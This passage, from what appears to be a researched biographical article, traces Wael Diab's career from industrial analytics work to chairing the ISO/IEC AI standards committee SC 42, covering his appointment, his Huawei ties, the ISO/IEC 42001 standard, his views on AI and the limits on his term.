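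An invented example shows why that separation matters. Of 10,000 daily checks on pumps, 100 involve a real fault. A model that finds 80 of the faults and raises 200 false alarms is right in 9,780 cases, or 97.8%. A model that never raises an alarm is useless, yet it is right in 9,900 cases, or 99%. The confusion matrix shows that this second model misses all 100 faults, which readers can't see from the accuracy figure alone.

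The framework was guidance, not a technical standard, and it did not recommend particular technologies. In Automation World's *A Blueprint for Applying Analytics to IIoT*, Diab compared it to the Kelley Blue Book, an American guide for car buyers. An engineer can test whether a switch follows the Power over Ethernet standard by measuring voltages and currents, but no similar test could show that a factory complied with the analytics framework, because two designers could read the same table of factors and reasonably choose different arrangements.

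Diab's contribution is hard to separate from his colleagues'. The Industrial Internet Consortium's *The Industrial Internet of Things Volume T3* (2017), the framework itself, lists him as one of the task group's three co-chairs and as one of the editors. The editors are in alphabetical order, so his being listed first doesn't show that he contributed most. Of the other two co-chairs, Harper worked on ABB's own architecture for industrial analytics, and William Sobel was chief strategy officer of the company VIMANA. Diab may well have been the least specialised of the three, much as he had been when he became responsible for the copper chapters of Ethernet in the First Mile.

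The task group was still called Industrial Analytics when the framework came out, in the same month that JTC 1 created SC 42. By February 2018 the group had become the Industrial AI Task Group. The later *Industrial IoT Artificial Intelligence Framework* (Diab, Ferraro and colleagues, 2022) is entirely about AI, but when JTC 1 chose Diab as its first AI chair, his known published work on AI was mostly about analysing data from machines.

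## Chair of the AI standards committee, 2017 to 2026

JTC 1 created SC 42 on 6 October 2017, at the end of a week-long meeting in Vladivostok. IEC (2017) reproduced the decision, Resolution 12, when it asked its management board to ratify the new committee. The resolution makes the United States the secretariat and appoints the chair in one sentence: "Wael Diab will serve as the Chair for SC 42." It does not include his employer, his nationality or a reason for choosing him. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists Diab among its officers under "USA (ANSI)".

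Eighteen national bodies, including those of China, Russia and the United States, approved the resolution, and none opposed it. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2-6 October 2017, Vladivostok, Russia* also lists Indonesia and the Netherlands at the meeting, but they may have been there only as observers.

JTC 1 had published AI vocabulary since 1995, including terms for machine learning and neural networks. It now wanted a full committee because AI products were multiplying and regulators were becoming interested. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2017), the AI committee and the Internet of Things committee would both adopt a "systems integration approach". This required a lot of coordination with other committees, which was Diab's job at the Industrial Internet Consortium.

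Under the current rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), a subcommittee's secretariat nominates its chair, and the parent committee approves the nominee by two-thirds of the votes cast. If the same procedure applied in 2017, ANSI, as secretariat, nominated Diab and JTC 1 approved him. The resolution does not show whether ANSI considered anyone else.

JTC 1 had recommended that SC 42 cover "societal concerns", but ISO's management board excluded them. At its first meeting, in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, SC 42 conceded that the term was very broad and partly outside JTC 1's field, but asked the board to lift the exclusion. The board agreed, and ISO and IEC completed the ratification in May. The change gave SC 42 a stronger claim to its later work on ethics.

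### A consolation for China?

Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), citing people familiar with the process, reported in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* that the choice of secretariat was "hotly contested" before ANSI won it. They described two other decisions as a consolation of sorts to China: holding the first meeting in Beijing and choosing Diab, then a senior director at Huawei, as chair.

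The unanimous vote is consistent with this, because national bodies often settle a dispute before a resolution comes to a vote and may then all support the result. Resolution 12 also looks a little like a package deal, since in it JTC 1 recorded that China had offered to host the first meeting and was interested in a vice-chair's post under an ISO scheme that pairs two national bodies.

The claim about Beijing is therefore plausible, but the claim about Diab is weaker. On paper the United States took both main posts, and China's interest in the vice-chair post suggests that it did not regard the chair as its own. Ding and colleagues also did not make clear whether their sources had called Diab's selection a consolation or this was their own reading.

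ANSI may have picked Diab for his experience, and his job at Huawei may have made an American chair easier for China to accept. This explanation fits all of these facts without requiring a deal between the two countries, and neither the resolution nor the ratification papers document one.

Ding and colleagues were more worried that China's strong start would let it shape the rules on AI ethics. China sent a large delegation to Beijing, including people from Huawei, Tencent and several universities, and won the leadership of a study group on computational methods. By November 2024 that subject had its own working group, still under a Chinese convenor. But the other four working groups had convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland and Japan, and none of SC 42's convenors in the joint groups with other committees was Chinese. China therefore did not come to dominate the committee's offices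 under Diab, although counting convenors is a crude measure of influence because any delegation can submit text.

### Huawei, Futurewei and the present

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to provide it with technology covered by US export controls. This complicated standards meetings, where engineers from rival companies explain designs to one another. In June 2020 the department allowed companies to share certain technology with Huawei without a licence if the purpose was to develop standards.

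The listing had no documented effect on Diab's position. SC 42 met in Dublin a month before it and in Tokyo five months after it, and he remained chair throughout. By May 2022 he was a vice-president at Futurewei, Huawei's US research subsidiary.

His present employer is unknown. Quality Digest's author biography, published with an October 2023 article, mentions more than 25 years with leading Silicon Valley companies but names none. Credo AI's *Wael Diab*, a 2024 speaker biography, also omits his employer. It uses the present tense for positions he held at the Industrial Internet Consortium in 2018, so parts of it were probably years old.

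The lack of an employer in these biographies does not show that Diab had left Huawei. His slides for a January 2019 talk also name no employer, though he was a Huawei senior director eight months earlier. A chair has a reason to leave the company out, because ISO and IEC require chairs to act "in a purely international capacity". The rule bars a chair from serving as a national delegate in the same committee. It contains no comparable restriction on employers, although Diab's tie to his employer has been more controversial than his national tie.

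### A chair without a vote

The chair of SC 42 cannot vote. If a vote is tied, the committee has to keep discussing the question. The chair's formal powers are mostly over procedure:

- running meetings so that members reach agreement on drafts;
- summing up the views expressed, and making sure that decisions are clear and in writing;
- taking "appropriate decisions" when a draft is out for comment or ballot;
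- keeping a strategic business plan and seeing that the committee follows it.

The committee appoints the convenors of its working groups, and the secretariat shares responsibility for management. ANSI's Heather Benko has been committee manager since the start. A chair can still have a good deal of influence, because summing up a long argument can affect what delegates think they have agreed. The published meeting summaries do not show how Diab has used this influence, because they list decisions but not the debates behind them.

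Diab's influence is easier to see in planning and outreach. In 2022 SC 42 approved a business plan "as prepared by the Chair". *Artificial Intelligence* (Diab, 2019), his slides for that January talk at a workshop of the UN's telecommunications agency ITU, lists him as convenor of SC 42's outreach group, as its liaison officer to the ISO committee on intelligent transport, and as JTC 1's liaison to an IEC group on ethics. This was much the same work he had done at the Industrial Internet Consortium, now with the backing of national standards bodies.

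The committee has grown quickly:

| Date | Participating members | Observers | Projects under way | Liaisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 22 | 11 | 10 | more than 20 |
| September 2024 | 40 | 25 | 44 | more than 70 |
| September 2025 | 49 | 26 | 61 | more than 85 |

The 2024 figures are from ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024), which elsewhere gives 45 participating members. Forty members is more likely, because it matches the growth of about 15% reported a year later. By September 2025 SC 42 had published 40 documents. ISO gave the committee its LDE award in 2023, and the business plan credits leadership and outreach, among other things. Much of the growth would probably have happened under any competent chair, because interest in AI rose over those years.

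SC 42 held six consecutive plenaries online from April 2020 to November 2022, some of them spread over two weeks. At the last one, it set up a group to handle the logistics of resolving comments on drafts, a problem Diab knew well from his work on Ethernet in the First Mile.

### One committee for all of AI

Diab calls his approach the "ecosystem" approach, and by 2024 he was calling it the "novel ecosystem approach" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the European standards body ETSI (Diab, 2024). The idea is that one committee should handle everything about AI that different industries have in common. SC 42 has working groups on basic concepts, data, trustworthiness, uses and computational methods. It starts from how people use AI and what regulators, businesses and the public want from it, and produces general technical documents that committees for particular industries then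 build on.

Several SC 42 publications are relevant to software that looks for tumours in hospital scans, for example. The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, gives the developer, the hospital and the regulator the same terms. The 5259 series covers the quality of the data used to train the system, a technical report covers bias, and ISO/IEC 38507 covers what the hospital's governing body should consider. A joint group with ISO's health informatics committee can add material specific to medicine.

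Without standards shared across industries, a company that sold AI to both hospitals and banks might have to work with two definitions of the same term. But a standard written for every industry has to be general. It can't set a limit on missed tumours, for example, so the hardest decisions remain with the medical committees and regulators.

The approach is also slow to produce foundational standards. Work on the vocabulary standard began in 2018. In April 2019 the working group replaced five competing definitions of "artificial intelligence" with one, and the standard came out in 2022, after 35 countries had voted on a draft. By September 2024 SC 42 was adding amendments for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

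To learn what different industries need, SC 42 collects use cases, which are short descriptions of particular applications. In 2019 Diab called them the "currency" between standards organisations, and the 2024 edition has more than 185. The committee also runs free public workshops twice a year, with about 800 registrations per session. The fourth workshop covered cinema and the fifth covered health care. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* shows Diab opening a day of the fifth workshop, which had talks on generative AI in drug research and AI in a doctor's own practice. JTC 1 says several new projects came out of the workshops but does not name them.

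The best-known product of Diab's tenure is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, not for how well a product performs. An organisation that adopts it has to set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor the results and correct problems. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation, and in 2025 the committee added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the auditors. A certificate is much stronger evidence that a company has a working process for managing AI than that any particular AI system is safe, because two certified companies can accept quite different levels of risk. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the standard in October 2019, approved a study justifying it in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October. Diab chaired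 the committee throughout, but the group on basic concepts, led by Paul Cotton of Canada, developed the standard.

### Diab's views on AI

Diab's public statements about AI mostly focus on getting people to adopt it responsibly. In the 2019 talk, he said trustworthiness was necessary for "broad market adoption". He accepted that some effects of AI, such as those on jobs, go well beyond information technology, and argued that standards could ease public concerns.

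He returned to the theme in a 2022 ANSI interview, *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization*. He said the committee's members needed a common vocabulary because engineers now sat with ethicists, lawyers and regulators, and even technologists from different fields misunderstood one another. He also argued that voluntary international standards would help companies meet regulations and reduce the cost of satisfying different requirements in different places. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on governments choosing to use the standards.

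Diab was more combative in *Forging a Positive AI Mindset* (2023). He complained that discussion of AI's future focused on the risks, and suggested that "it could be unethical not to develop AI", given what it might have done for coronavirus vaccines. He wrote that problems with bias, transparency and privacy were "driven by unscrupulous use of the technology, not the technology itself".

This last claim is hard to defend. A hospital can train a system in good faith on records that include too few women, and the system may then work worse for women. One of Diab's own 2019 slides, taken from the consultancy Accenture, lists "inadvertent algorithmic consequences" among the common ethical issues. SC 42 would also have much less reason to write standards on data quality and bias if bad intentions were the main problem.

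The same slide lists "the singularity", usually understood as a point at which AI improves itself beyond human control or understanding. Diab's other 2019 slides do not discuss it. Neither those slides nor the 2022 interview covers the most severe risks that AI researchers debate, such as losing control of a highly capable system or someone using AI to build a biological weapon. This may reflect his role as much as his own views, since a chair speaks for a committee of dozens of countries, which have not agreed on how serious those risks are.

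SC 42 has published a document on the controllability of AI systems, and its newer projects include human oversight, the reporting of AI incidents and the risks of generative AI. In that document, controllability is an engineering property, roughly whether an operator can step in and change what a system is doing. That would be useful in an emergency, but it does not ensure that a very capable system will not resist.

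The 2025 business plan from ISO/IEC JTC 1 indicates the committee's priorities. The working group on data planned to look at AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, within twelve months. The group on uses put possible agent projects in its three-year plan, although companies were already selling agents. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, appears only once, as a "potential" topic for the computational group in five years or more. The plan belongs to the whole committee, but its main theme and some of its wording are Diab's. Like his 2019 slides and his 2022 interview, it describes AI as changing "how we live, work and play".

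### The end of the term

An older copy of ISO's committee page lists Diab's term as ending at the end of 2024. By June 2026, ISO listed the end date as the end of 2027, so he had received a three-year extension, the longest the rules allow. An extension requires the same two-thirds majority in JTC 1 as a first appointment. Diab's links with Huawei evidently did not prevent him from winning that majority, though how members voted is unknown.

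Diab's dates as chair appear to exceed the ISO and IEC limit of nine years in the same committee. The end of 2027 is more than ten years after the Vladivostok resolution and more than nine and a half years after the ratification in May 2018. The total is exactly nine years only if counted from January 2019, which would make the first term six years and the extension three. ISO may have counted that way, or its management board, which can allow exceptions, may have granted one.

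2027 is very likely to be Diab's last year as chair. Around the end of 2026, twelve months before his term ends, ISO is due to ask ANSI for a new candidate or an extension. From then on ANSI can also nominate a "chair elect", who would spend up to a year learning the job before taking over.
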